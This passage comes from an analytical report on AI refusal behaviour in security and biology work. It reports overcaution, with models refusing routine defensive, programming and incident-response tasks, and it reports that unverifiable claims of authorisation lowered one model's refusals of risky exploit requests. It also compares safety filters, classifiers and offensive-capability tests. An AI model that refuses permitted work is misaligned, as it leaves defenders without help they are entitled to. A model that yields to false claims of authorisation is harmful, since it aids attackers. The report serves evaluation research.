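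Opus 5.5 therefore refused two sets of requests at very different rates, although the benchmark treats them as the same. The checkable analyses specified the files to search and a fixed form for the finding, while the others were more open requests to find a flaw. Three quarters of the others also came from Vulhub, so the kind of software may matter as much as the wording. Either way, Opus 5.5 could well refuse one code review from a security worker and help with the next.

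The models also differed in how early they refused. All but two of GPT-6 Astra's 865 refusals were immediate. GPT-6.1 Sol used an average of 262 tokens (the word fragments models process) before refusing, compared with 26,533 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 4.8 used 246,873, enough for a long stretch of work.

An early block wastes less of a defender's time and leaves an attacker with less usable work. Twelve refused tasks still produced a working proof of concept or exploit, all of them with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra, which tended to stop late. But an early block comes before the model has opened the source code, so it can only be based on the text of the request. Nearly all of the closed models' refusals came from the providers' filters, not from the models.

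### A fixed rule that beats every model

A rule that answers every analysis and refuses everything else needs no judgement, yet it scores higher than all ten models. The calculation uses the discrimination score, with grades 1 and 2 counted as safe:

- Safe requests: 430 analyses + 157 lower-risk proofs of concept = 587
- Risky requests: 273 higher-risk proofs of concept + 430 exploits = 703
- Share of safe requests answered: 430 ÷ 587 = 0.733
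- Share of risky requests refused: 703 ÷ 703 = 1
- Score: 0.733 + 1 − 1 = 0.733

GPT-6 Astra had the best score of the ten. Like the rule, it refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, but it also refused five requests for analysis. It therefore answered 425 of the 587 safe requests and scored 0.724.

A model that refuses every proof of concept can score at most 0.733, however well it handles analyses. To score higher, it would have to answer many of the lower-risk proofs of concept and few of the higher-risk ones. Only two closed models answered any proofs of concept, and neither could reliably tell the two kinds apart.

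GPT-5.6 Terra did refuse higher-risk proofs of concept more often than lower-risk ones. It refused 35 of the 273 higher-risk requests (13%) and 6 of the 157 lower-risk ones (4%). That nine-percentage-point increase is the largest among the ten models, but Terra still answered 87% of the higher-risk requests.

Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the lower-risk requests but only 75.8% of the higher-risk ones. With this many requests, the 17-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The kind of flaw may explain it. Typical grade 1 tasks are memory errors that only crash a program, while many grade 4 tasks involve ordinary-looking input to a web application. Anthropic lists exploit work on memory corruption among the activities its classifiers should block, so a filter could easily react more strongly to a harmless crash than to a web request that gives an attacker control of a server. Saebo and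 colleagues did not test this explanation.

Although the experts often disagreed, two experts differed on whether a request was safe or risky in only 17.6% of comparisons. A model that answered every analysis request, refused every exploit request and misjudged 17.6% of the proofs of concept would answer about 95% of the safe requests and 7% of the risky ones, for a score of about 0.88. A model could therefore score well above the fixed rule without exceeding the judgement of a single expert.

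The size of that room depends on what counts as safe. If only grade 1 does, the fixed rule scores 430 ÷ 529 = 0.813, and a strict model looks better. If grade 3 also counts as safe, the rule scores 430 ÷ 667 = 0.645. If every proof of concept is acceptable, it scores 0.5. Saebo and colleagues report results for several thresholds and don't claim that any one is correct. A model that refuses nothing, such as GLM 5.3, scores 0 at all of them.

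A developer could reasonably choose the rule on purpose, because it is predictable and hard to argue with, and it keeps a public model from giving out attacks. That developer should be judged on the policy, since the score isn't evidence of careful decisions about particular requests. The same goes for the open-weight models, whose policy is to answer.

### When users explain themselves

Security workers often try to avoid a refusal by saying who they are. Saebo and colleagues tested this with five models on 50 of the tasks, adding one of four explanations to each request: a university assignment, work on a company's own security team, a penetration test with written authorisation, or a benchmark for AI models.

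Adding an explanation to the request hardly changed how GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash responded, but it made Opus 5.5 less helpful. Opus 5.5 still refused everything risky, and the number of analyses it answered fell from 39 of 50 to between 27 and 37, depending on the explanation. Saying the request was for a university assignment had the worst effect, so a student who honestly describes a course exercise may get less help than someone who gives no explanation.

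GPT-5.6 Terra refused 42 of the 77 risky requests in the subset without an explanation, and between 16 and 39 with one, depending on the explanation. Anyone can type any of the four explanations, so a model that refuses less when given one also becomes more helpful to people who lie. Each model had a single attempt, so the smaller changes could be noise, but the fall from 42 to 16 is too large for that.

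The benchmark starts a new session for every request, which may understate risk because a real user would build on earlier answers. When GPT-5.6 Terra was allowed to keep its work from one stage to the next, its refusals fell only from 44 to 41, and its success rate on risky requests rose by six points. This is weak evidence, from one model and 50 tasks, but it suggests that continuous sessions would not change the main results much.

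### Refusals that follow the wording

Older evidence also suggests that models react to vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 requests, all from teams defending computer systems in a sanctioned competition. Models refused 12.2% of them, with rates ranging from 6.6% for an open-source model to 19.5% for one built with an emphasis on safety. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of requests with the same meaning but none of those words. The difference remained when requests stated that the work was authorised.

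*CyberDualEval* doesn't include Google's Gemini models, but *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) compares them with Claude and GPT models from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers asked agents to attack web pages with planted flaws. The first round used bare dummy pages that appeared under the addresses of real websites, so no real system was at risk. In that round, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13% of requests, Gemini 3 Flash 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 85%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max refused all of them.

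The second round placed detailed pages containing flaws inside real websites in government, health care, power and transport. Jones and colleagues think models should always refuse to attack such sites. Both Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash now refused nothing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused at most 5%. GPT-5.2 refused 62%, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max was the only other model with a meaningful refusal rate. The instructions differed between the rounds, so the change of target can't explain the whole drop in refusals. Still, the Claude models refused most requests about dummy pages and none about what looked like a hospital or a power company, the reverse of what a safeguard should do.

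These figures are also a reason not to rank whole families. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked much more permissive than Claude in the first round and about the same in the second. All of these models predate the Claude and GPT models in *CyberDualEval*, and Anthropic and OpenAI have tightened their filters since.

Some recent refusals are of work unrelated to attacks. *GlobeBench* (October 2026) measures how well a model can predict what a simulated environment, such as a game or a computer program, will do next. All 3,696 provider refusals came from four Claude models, and 3,674 of them cited Anthropic's restrictions on security content. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 374 of the 526 programming items and 11 of the 334 game items, while Claude Opus 5.5 refused 295 programming items and 53 game items. The programming items apparently look enough like security work to trigger the filter.

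Refusals can also hurt defenders in an emergency. In *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how well agents handle a break-in that has already happened, Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at an exercise about a worm in npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. Its overall score averages only the other nine exercises, so a company choosing a model by that score wouldn't learn that Opus 4.7 might refuse to help at all during one kind of attack.

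None of these three benchmarks includes enough risky requests to calculate a discrimination score, and some of the refusals may result from a deliberately wide safety margin, which Anthropic made wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. The refusals still show that the 28% to 62% refusal rates *CyberDualEval* measured on safe requests are not just a result of how it defined "safe".

### The US government's test of GLM-5.2

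For open-weight models, the more pressing concern is which requests they will fulfil. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, examined the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 in July 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refuses openly malicious requests but not those that are merely dangerous.

CAISI first put 30 questions to GLM-5.2, all with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. They covered sabotage, exploit development and getting past common defences, among other things. The model refused most of them. It also resisted publicly known jailbreaks fairly well, and those jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

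CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building exploits step by step for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. None of the tasks included a stated malicious aim. The researchers counted how many messages the model completed before it refused or a filter stopped it, up to a maximum of 300. The model never refused.

The model also answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models CAISI tested, and in more detail, though fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI checked whether the answers were detailed, but not whether they were accurate. Its questions are private, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous they were.

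CAISI, a US agency, compared a Chinese model with American ones under different conditions. The closed models had their public filters on, while GLM-5.2 ran on CAISI's own machines with none. This fairly reflects what an attacker would encounter, because anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can run it that way. But the test compares whole products, so it doesn't show how the underlying models would behave without filters.

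The result for exploits matches SaferAI's, and GLM-5.3 answered everything in *CyberDualEval*. As with GLM-5 in *RefusalBench*, the family seems to refuse mainly when users state bad intentions, which protects against careless or impulsive users more than against someone who leaves the intention out. CAISI left the model's refusal training intact, so its figures are a lower limit on the help a determined person could get.

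### Whether a model should refuse every exploit

*CyberDualEval* counts every refusal to write an exploit as a success, and Saebo and colleagues write that all safety-aligned models should refuse such requests. Many security professionals would disagree, because an exploit is often the only proof that a flaw matters. Without one, a maintainer may have to decide whether to drop other work for an error that no attacker could reach.

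AI has made this problem worse. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MobileCybench* that agents now report flaws faster than maintainers can review them. For example, a single Firefox release fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla credited Claude Mythos Preview with finding, about ten times as many security fixes as Mozilla used to ship in a month. Zhang and colleagues propose checking each report by running its exploit against a copy of the application and seeing which security rule it breaks. This works only if the model that finds the flaw will also write the exploit.

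Testers also need attacks after a flaw has been repaired. In a case OpenAI uses to illustrate defensive work, a user with verified access asks GPT-5.5 for a proof of concept based on a published flaw, to confirm that a repair works in a system they have permission to test. Five of the seven closed models in *CyberDualEval* would have refused a request like that, even if the proof of concept only made a program crash.

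*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Fichman, Bodenheimer and colleagues, 2026), from Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, argues that bans on whole topics lead to inconsistent decisions and hold back legitimate defenders. It argues that a policy should instead weigh how much a particular answer would help an attack against how much it would help a defence. By that standard, an exploit for an old flaw that most people have already repaired could be acceptable, while one for a flaw in equipment that few owners can update might not be.

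Anthropic accepts much of this, but a filter can't detect who is doing the work or who authorised it. Attackers can also turn public flaw reports and patches into exploits, so Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically. Many organisations install patches late, and an exploit that appears in the meantime works against all of them.

Verified access is the practical compromise, and it considerably changes the size of the gap. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues had five agents attack 13 Android applications on test systems. They used accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic had approved for security work. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused nothing, nor did GLM-5.2, which needs no approval. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request for a proof of concept or exploit in *CyberDualEval*. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that much of its strictness depends on the account.

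Claude remained stricter even with approval. Opus 4.8 refused at some point in 25.0% of its runs and Opus 5 in 42.4%. Most of these 66 runs ended with the refusal, but 11 still produced a working attack. Opus 4.8 refused mostly when asked to write a malicious app (21 of 52 runs) and rarely when attacking from a remote account (3 of 44). The researchers lacked some transcripts and searched the GPT and GLM transcripts for common refusal phrases, so they may have missed a few refusals, but hardly enough to close the gap.

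Anthropic reorganised its programme soon afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, since October 2026 the lowest tier, Defense Access, has covered checking whether a reported flaw is real, and individuals can apply for it. Exploit development starts at the next tier, Red Team Access, which only organisations can join. An independent researcher who hunts flaws for rewards can therefore get help confirming a flaw but not developing a full exploit. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still have some requests blocked.

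OpenAI also has two tiers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that the first, Daybreak Blue, removes the extra filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, though the model still declines some requests, such as attacking live systems. The second, Daybreak Red, provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, a special model that by OpenAI's count completes 95% of a set of sensitive requests.

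Refusing to write exploits is a defensible rule for anonymous users, but it serves approved testers poorly. All 1,290 requests in *CyberDualEval* could be legitimate for a tester with permission, and a model that answers only the analysis requests would help with a third of them. The benchmark's scores measure how well a model serves the general public, so they are a poor guide for a company choosing a tool for its security team.

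### What would settle the size of the gap

The easiest improvement would be to rerun *CyberDualEval* several times per model, from both an ordinary and a verified account. Comparing the accounts would separate the model's own strictness from restrictions tied to the account, and repeating the runs would show whether results such as Opus 4.8's reversed preference are stable. The new runs should include Gemini and Grok, which the original left out, and the latest Claude and GPT models. The open-weight models should run on the testers' own machines, so that a hosting company's filter can't affect the results.

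The benchmark's safe requests consist of analyses and simple proofs of concept. It should also include reading logs, repairing known flaws and cleaning up after a break-in, which take up much of a defender's day. Adding those tasks would probably raise the scores of strict closed models, but the refusals in *SecRespond* suggest that some would still fail on them. Working defenders should help label the requests, and the labels should show whether a proof of concept is acceptable for anyone or only for approved testers.

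Graders should score what the model wrote as well as what the user requested. A model asked for a harmless crash might supply a finished attack, and one asked for an exploit might return something that doesn't work. Saebo and colleagues propose this approach but expect it to be difficult because a model's answers vary between runs.

The most informative addition would be a set of recently patched flaws with no public exploit. A refusal would then withhold something people couldn't simply look up, and the researchers could compare how often each model complies and succeeds while many systems are still unpatched. They would have to keep the tasks private and publish the results only after most users had installed the patches.

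## Whether the country, the developer or the filter explains the differences

The most likely causes of the differences between models are the country where the developer is based, the developer's own policy, and the filter around the model. The evidence for a country effect is weak so far. Anthropic clearly stands out for its strictness, much of which seems to come from its filter.

### Country

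Weidener and colleagues looked for a country effect in the harmless *RefusalBench* requests, which are about ordinary human proteins, because differences there can't come from the danger of the target. They compared models from US and Asian developers and got a p-value of 0.393, which means that if there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time.

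Strictness doesn't follow national lines either. Of the Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 refused more than any US model, while DeepSeek V3.2 refused only 0.6% of all requests. Single developers also account for much of the national averages. The US models refused 22.2% of the harmless requests on average, and the Asian models refused 16.8%. Without Kimi K2.6, the Asian average falls to 1.9%. Without the four Claude models, the US average falls to 9.9%, most of which comes from GPT-5.5.

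The sample is small for comparing countries. It includes only one European model, Mistral Large 3, which refused 0.4% of requests. *BioTIER* includes three Mistral models, which refused between 9.1% and 10.2% of its dangerous prompts, but one company can't represent Europe. Five of the US models refused between 32% and 77% of the harmless requests, while the other six refused 4.3% or less. With differences that large within one country, the test could easily miss a moderate difference between countries. Weidener and colleagues report the result as a failure to detect an effect, not as proof that none exists.

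The test also covers only harmless requests. On the dual-use requests in the same data, the median US model refused 81.7% and the median Asian model 8.9%. However, four of the eleven US models are Claude models. Counted by developer, three of the seven US companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) had a model that refused more than 80% of these requests, as did one of the five Asian companies (Moonshot AI). These are too few companies to show whether country explains the difference.

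The comparison between the two countries is also largely a comparison of open and closed models. Marshall and colleagues class all eight Chinese models in *BioTIER* as open-weight, while most of the US models are closed. Among open-weight models, the two countries' models overlap in strictness. China's GLM-5.2 is stricter than Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and looser than OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B.

A model's country of origin matters for some subjects. Weidener and colleagues cite Pan and Xu, who found that Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions in Chinese much more often than other models do, but nobody has shown anything similar for biology.

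### Developer

For Anthropic, the developer effect is large. Weidener and colleagues used a regression, which in effect compares requests of the same task type and risk level, and found an odds ratio for refusal of 21 for Anthropic's models against all the others. The odds of refusal are the number of refused requests divided by the number of the rest. If other models refuse 20 requests in 100, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Odds 21 times as high are 5.25, which corresponds to 84 refusals in 100, or 4.2 times as many refusals rather than 21 times.

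The estimate has two confidence intervals, or ranges of values that fit the data reasonably well. The narrow one, 14.6 to 30.3, allows for replies to the same prompt tending to be alike. The wide one, 5.7 to 77.6, allows for replies from the same model being alike. The wide one is the better guide, as Weidener and colleagues acknowledge, because the data contain only four Claude models. Hundreds of replies from Opus 4.5 are good evidence about that model but much weaker evidence about Anthropic's models in general. Even so, an odds ratio of 5.7 would raise refusals from 20 in 100 to about 59.

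The Claude models refused every dual-use request, which makes the ratio hard to estimate for those requests. Excluding dual-use requests lowers the ratio to 12.9, with a wide interval of 3.4 to 48.6, but the effect is still clear.

The regression compares Anthropic with all other developers, so it doesn't show that the developer predicts refusals in general. Outside Anthropic, the developer often doesn't predict them. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused about twice as many of the dual-use requests as its GPT-5.4 Mini. When Weidener and colleagues grouped the models by which prompts they refused, rather than how many, the Claude models were in the same group as Kimi K2.6, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 Mini.

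Refusal rates also change between generations of the same family. In *BioTIER*, Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused about 9% to 12% of dangerous prompts and most of the Gemini 3 models about 45% to 54%. OpenAI's GPT-4 models refused 11% to 26% and its GPT-5 models 47% to 73%. Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 and older Sonnet 4 were far more permissive than its other models. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to ASL-3, a set of stricter protections that Anthropic applies to its most capable models. If they are right, the protections applied to a Claude model are a better guide to how permissive it is than the family name.

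### Filter

Of Anthropic's 2,223 refusals in *RefusalBench*, 2,218 (99.8%) carried the same reason code, "safety policy". Weidener and colleagues conclude that the odds ratio measures Anthropic's whole service, including any filter, and not the model alone.

The 99.8% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scoring rules automatically gave that code to replies that a provider had filtered. Better evidence is that all 300 refusals by the four Claude models on the fifteen openly harmful control prompts came back as filtered content. Changing the standing instructions also hardly affected the Claude models. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 refused every borderline and dual-use request under four alternative instructions, including one that described the user as a credentialed researcher. A filter unaffected by the instructions would produce this pattern, but so could a model firmly trained to refuse.

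If a filter is responsible, it does more than search for the names of dangerous organisms. When the target came from a borderline pathogen, the Claude models refused 35% of requests to write a script and 100% of other requests.

Two other benchmarks directly separated provider filtering from the model's own refusals. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo and colleagues recorded 5,614 refusals by the seven closed models, of which 5,586 (99.5%) came from provider filters or automatic switches to a weaker model. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute and colleagues searched each agent's record for the message or code that a provider sends when it blocks a request, and counted the model's own refusals separately. The table compares the two kinds of refusal.

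| Test | Model | Stopped by the provider | Declined by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine biology tasks | GPT-5.5 | 40% of tasks | 4% of tasks |
| Judging whether those tasks are acceptable | GPT-5.5 | 40% of tasks | 20% of tasks |
| All security requests | seven closed models | 5,586 refusals | 28 refusals |
| Security subset, new session for each request | GPT-5.6 Terra | 43 refusals | 1 refusal |
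| Security subset, one session for each flaw | GPT-5.6 Terra | 35 refusals | 6 refusals |

The percentages for GPT-5.5 are shares of all tasks, including those that never reached the model. It received only 60% of the routine tasks and declined about one in fifteen of those. When the researchers asked it to judge the tasks instead of doing them, it declined a third of the ones it received, so it can evidently be more cautious than it is in ordinary work.

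None of these figures shows what a model would have done if the filter had let the request through. The filter usually acts first, so it can block requests that the model would have refused anyway. Results for GPT-5.6 Terra suggest this overlap. When the model kept its work from one stage to the next, the filter blocked fewer requests and the model declined more, while the combined total hardly changed. A single run could show such a shift by chance.

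### The same name at different times

A clearer example is the change Google made to its service between two tests. The table shows the results when Marshall and colleagues repeated the *BioTIER* test on four closed models with the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, May | Dangerous prompts refused, 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
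| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Gemini's refusal rate rose by 28 percentage points in 52 days. None of its refusals came from Google's service in May, but almost all of them did in July. Gemini answered about as many harmless prompts as before, so on this test the filter Google added barely affected ordinary users.

The July result also shows why a filter's share of refusals can mislead. In May, without the filter, the model refused 45.5% of the dangerous prompts. It would presumably have refused many of them again in July, but the filter blocked them first. A tester who saw only the July data could wrongly conclude that Gemini has almost no refusal training. For the same reason, the 99.5% in *CyberDualEval* doesn't show how often the closed models there would refuse without a filter.

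Before the change, Gemini looked more permissive than the other large American developers' models. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of three biosecurity tasks for agents, reports no substantial refusals by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at one of the tasks, a disguised request about evading the screening of DNA orders.

GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 became more permissive over the same weeks. Marshall and colleagues found that the changes went in the same direction across most topics, and that the service's own refusal rate, as opposed to the model's, changed too, but they don't identify a cause. GPT-5.5 refused 22 percentage points more of the dangerous prompts than Gemini in May and 21 points fewer in July, so any ranking of OpenAI and Google from that summer depends on when the models were tested.

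### The same model on different hosts

Many companies host the same open-weight models, but they differ in price, speed, how far they compress the model, and the safety filters they add. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) concludes that a model's name isn't enough to predict how the service will behave. The study measured mainly price, speed and usage, so its conclusion is only indirect evidence about refusals.

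The best evidence on refusals is Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3. On general safety prompts, the discrimination score calculated from refusal rates was 0.28 for Moonshot's own filtered service and about 0.83 for another host without a filter. Moonshot's filter added little protection and blocked most of the harmless requests. Only the filtered version used extended reasoning, so the filter may not explain the whole difference. It probably explains most of it, because Moonshot's service returned empty replies to most of the harmless prompts, and a model that decided to refuse after reasoning would normally write a refusal.

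This may help explain why the earlier Kimi K2.6 was much stricter in *RefusalBench* than in *BioTIER*. In *RefusalBench*, it barely distinguished harmless from dual-use requests. Nobody has checked whether a filter was involved. If one was, Kimi K2.6 ranked as the strictest Asian model in the country comparison because of its host's filter rather than the model itself.

Filters can also distort tests of knowledge. Agarwal gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio, the biology counterpart of the chemistry test that Reflection used. Anthropic's filter blocked 757 of them. The model scored 65.1% on the rest but only 26.4% overall, about what guessing would achieve, because blocked questions counted as wrong.

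### Whether a host can add an equal gate

A host can add its own filter to a model that another company developed. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that providers apply while a model is running, Google's cloud service uses its own classifier to detect child sexual abuse material in images sent to the Claude models it hosts. A host of an open-weight model has the model's parameters, so it could also use probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal signals while it runs.

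A small host would probably start with a free classifier. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tests six of them on 73 tasks from *BioSecBench-Refusal*, of which 33 conceal a hazard and 40 are routine. The testers pasted each task's data file into the text, ran every classifier three times and used the majority result.

Meta's Llama Guard 4 did best, with a discrimination score of 0.21. It caught 76% of the 33 hazards but also blocked 55% of the 40 routine tasks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 24% of the hazards and blocked 28% of the routine tasks, so its score was slightly below zero. Nvidia's Nemotron classifier caught 9% of the hazards and blocked 12% of the routine tasks.

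Mistral's Shieldstral gives each request a danger score, and the host chooses the cutoff. No cutoff worked, because Shieldstral scored the routine tasks as more dangerous on average than the concealed hazards. It gave its highest score to a request for a genetic toolkit for *Salmonella*. At its most aggressive setting, it caught 24% of the hazards and blocked more than half of the routine work.

The classifiers often flagged hazards for the wrong reason. Llama Guard 4's weapons category flagged legitimate research 34 times and hazards only 3 times. The model flagged most of the hazards as "Code Interpreter Abuse", apparently because the requests contained scripts or sequence files. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, labelled a project to control malaria with modified mosquitoes as sexual content. Nearly all the routine tasks that most classifiers blocked named a well-known disease or organism, such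 as *Salmonella*, malaria or Ebola.

LatchBio's title is stronger than its test can support. The hazards were deliberately made hard to spot, and recognising a toxin from its sequence is difficult for a small classifier that can't run tools. Only two of the six classifiers received instructions about biosecurity, and the test doesn't cover openly dangerous requests, which a simple classifier might catch. It also provides little evidence on whether commercial gates are better. Nearly all the closed configurations in the full benchmark scored below zero, so Llama Guard 4's 0.21 compares rather well, although it comes from a subset of the tasks.

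A host could therefore probably match the closed providers on concealed hazards, mainly because those providers do badly on them. To match Anthropic's near-total refusal of openly dangerous biology, the host would need a classifier that performs better than these six have, or would have to block a great deal of ordinary work. Either way, the filter would cover only that host's customers.

### The comparison that would settle it

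Testers could settle the question by running one model with and without its provider's filter, on the same prompts, in the same week and with the same reasoning setting, and recording whether the model and the filter each refuse each request. The share of requests that only the filter refuses is what the filter adds. The smaller that share is, the more of a closed model's strictness an open-weight developer could copy.

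Most benchmarks still count the model's own refusals and the provider's filter blocks together. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, counts provider blocks and empty replies as refusals in its *BioTIER* runs, without checking what the model would have written. SecureBio plans to score model-level refusals separately.

For open-weight models, anyone with enough hardware can run the comparison now, and repeating the Kimi K3 audit with extended reasoning on in both versions would be a good start. Comparing closed models this way requires the developer's cooperation, because only the developer can switch the filter off. OpenAI allowed this for SecureBio's test on a single topic before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. Only the early variant needed the classifiers to refuse, so OpenAI had evidently moved some of the caution from the filter into the model within one release cycle. Anthropic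 could offer a similar test with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model.

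## How capable the more willing models are

A willing model can replace a strict one only if it can do the task. Testers usually express the capability gap between open-weight and closed models as a lag in months. They find the closed model whose scores an open-weight model matches and count the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so if it does as well as a closed model from February, its lag is four months. The lag doesn't predict when open-weight models will match today's best closed model, which may be a bigger improvement than earlier closed models were.

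### The lag in security

In July 2026 AISI tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in two ways. The first test was 70 short tasks in areas such as web attacks, reverse engineering and cryptography, ranging from tasks for technically trained novices to ones that usually require ten years' experience. The second was The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Each model attempted it ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

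The table shows which closed models the two matched. It also includes CAISI's separate estimates from the same month.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
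| AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4 Pro | none (worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | over 7 months |
| CAISI, all security tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

AISI's published estimate that open-weight models trail by four to seven months leaves out DeepSeek's poor result on the network. In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so the lag has shrunk. AISI warns that the smaller lag doesn't show whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

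The open-weight models were also much cheaper, so a person who switches to a willing model often saves money. At the developers' advertised prices, one full run at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

CAISI calculates its lag from a single ability score for each model, which it estimates from many benchmarks at once:

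probability of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. On CAISI's published scale, 400 more points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points above the task's difficulty would solve it ten times in eleven. The method can compare models that were given different tests. But it assumes that one number describes a model's ability on every kind of security task, which is doubtful for GLM-5.2.

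### Short tasks and long attacks

Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines against three sets of challenges for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026). The model solved three short technical tasks that required several stages of exploitation and a change of approach when the first attempt failed. It solved none of the long attack scenarios or open-ended searches for new flaws in real software.

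In the long scenarios, GLM-5.2 often scouted the target or completed an early stage of the attack, but it couldn't get through the later steps. Irregular rates it close to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overall, but those three did better on the long scenarios. Irregular concludes that GLM-5.2's individual techniques are about as sophisticated as theirs, but that it is worse at sustained work over many dependent steps. On AISI's simulated network, GLM-5.2 also kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

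Newer open-weight models still have this weakness. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), Reflection tested its own model and other open-weight models on 50 of Irregular's challenges. The two best models solved 31. Most models solved nearly all the easy challenges, but none solved more than six of the fourteen hard ones, and the ten long scenarios remained mostly unsolved. Reflection used its general-purpose agent software, and the models might have done better with software designed for security work.

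In ordinary searches for security flaws, the software around a model can matter more than the model. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Semgrep, in which tools looked for flaws that let one user open another user's records. The score combines the share of real flaws found with the share of reports that were correct. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, while two set-ups of Claude Code scored 37% and 28%. Semgrep's purpose-built system scored between 53% and 61%. A security worker with good tools might lose very little by switching models after a refusal.

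### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters later that month. Before it did, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2 and the closed models that are best at security.

One of the tests was ExploitBench, which covers 41 recent flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. Each model receives a vulnerable version of the engine and tries to build the strongest attack it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones reached, averaged over the flaws. The milestones start with running the faulty code and end with running the attacker's own code on the target. Because partial progress counts, Kimi K3 scored 32% without completing an attack.

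| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 57% (Mythos Preview, in CAISI's earlier test) |
| Flaws on which the model ran its own code | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | not given | 1 in 10 runs | 6 and 7 in 10 runs for the top two |

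Although Kimi K3 completed the full attack only once, the institutes conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. The simulated network is easier than most real ones, since it has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack route that its designers built in.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers ran the closed American models with the providers' filters switched off, to measure the most they could do. The public versions have those filters on and would do much less.

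Z.ai lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 76.5% on ExploitBench, close to the top. But when Saebo and colleagues tested it in November through an ordinary account, it succeeded on none of the risky requests because OpenAI's filter blocked them all. Although the tests use different flaws, the filter clearly determines how much of the model's ability the public can use.

According to The Next Web, SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on security and biology tasks, but Opus 4.7's refusals left the security comparison incomplete. Without the developer's cooperation, testers can therefore measure willing models fairly well but can only guess how far ahead the models that refuse are.

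### What Z.ai released with GLM-5.3

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, closed much of the remaining gap. The company announced it on 14 August 2026 and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments during the two-week delay before publication, according to Axios.

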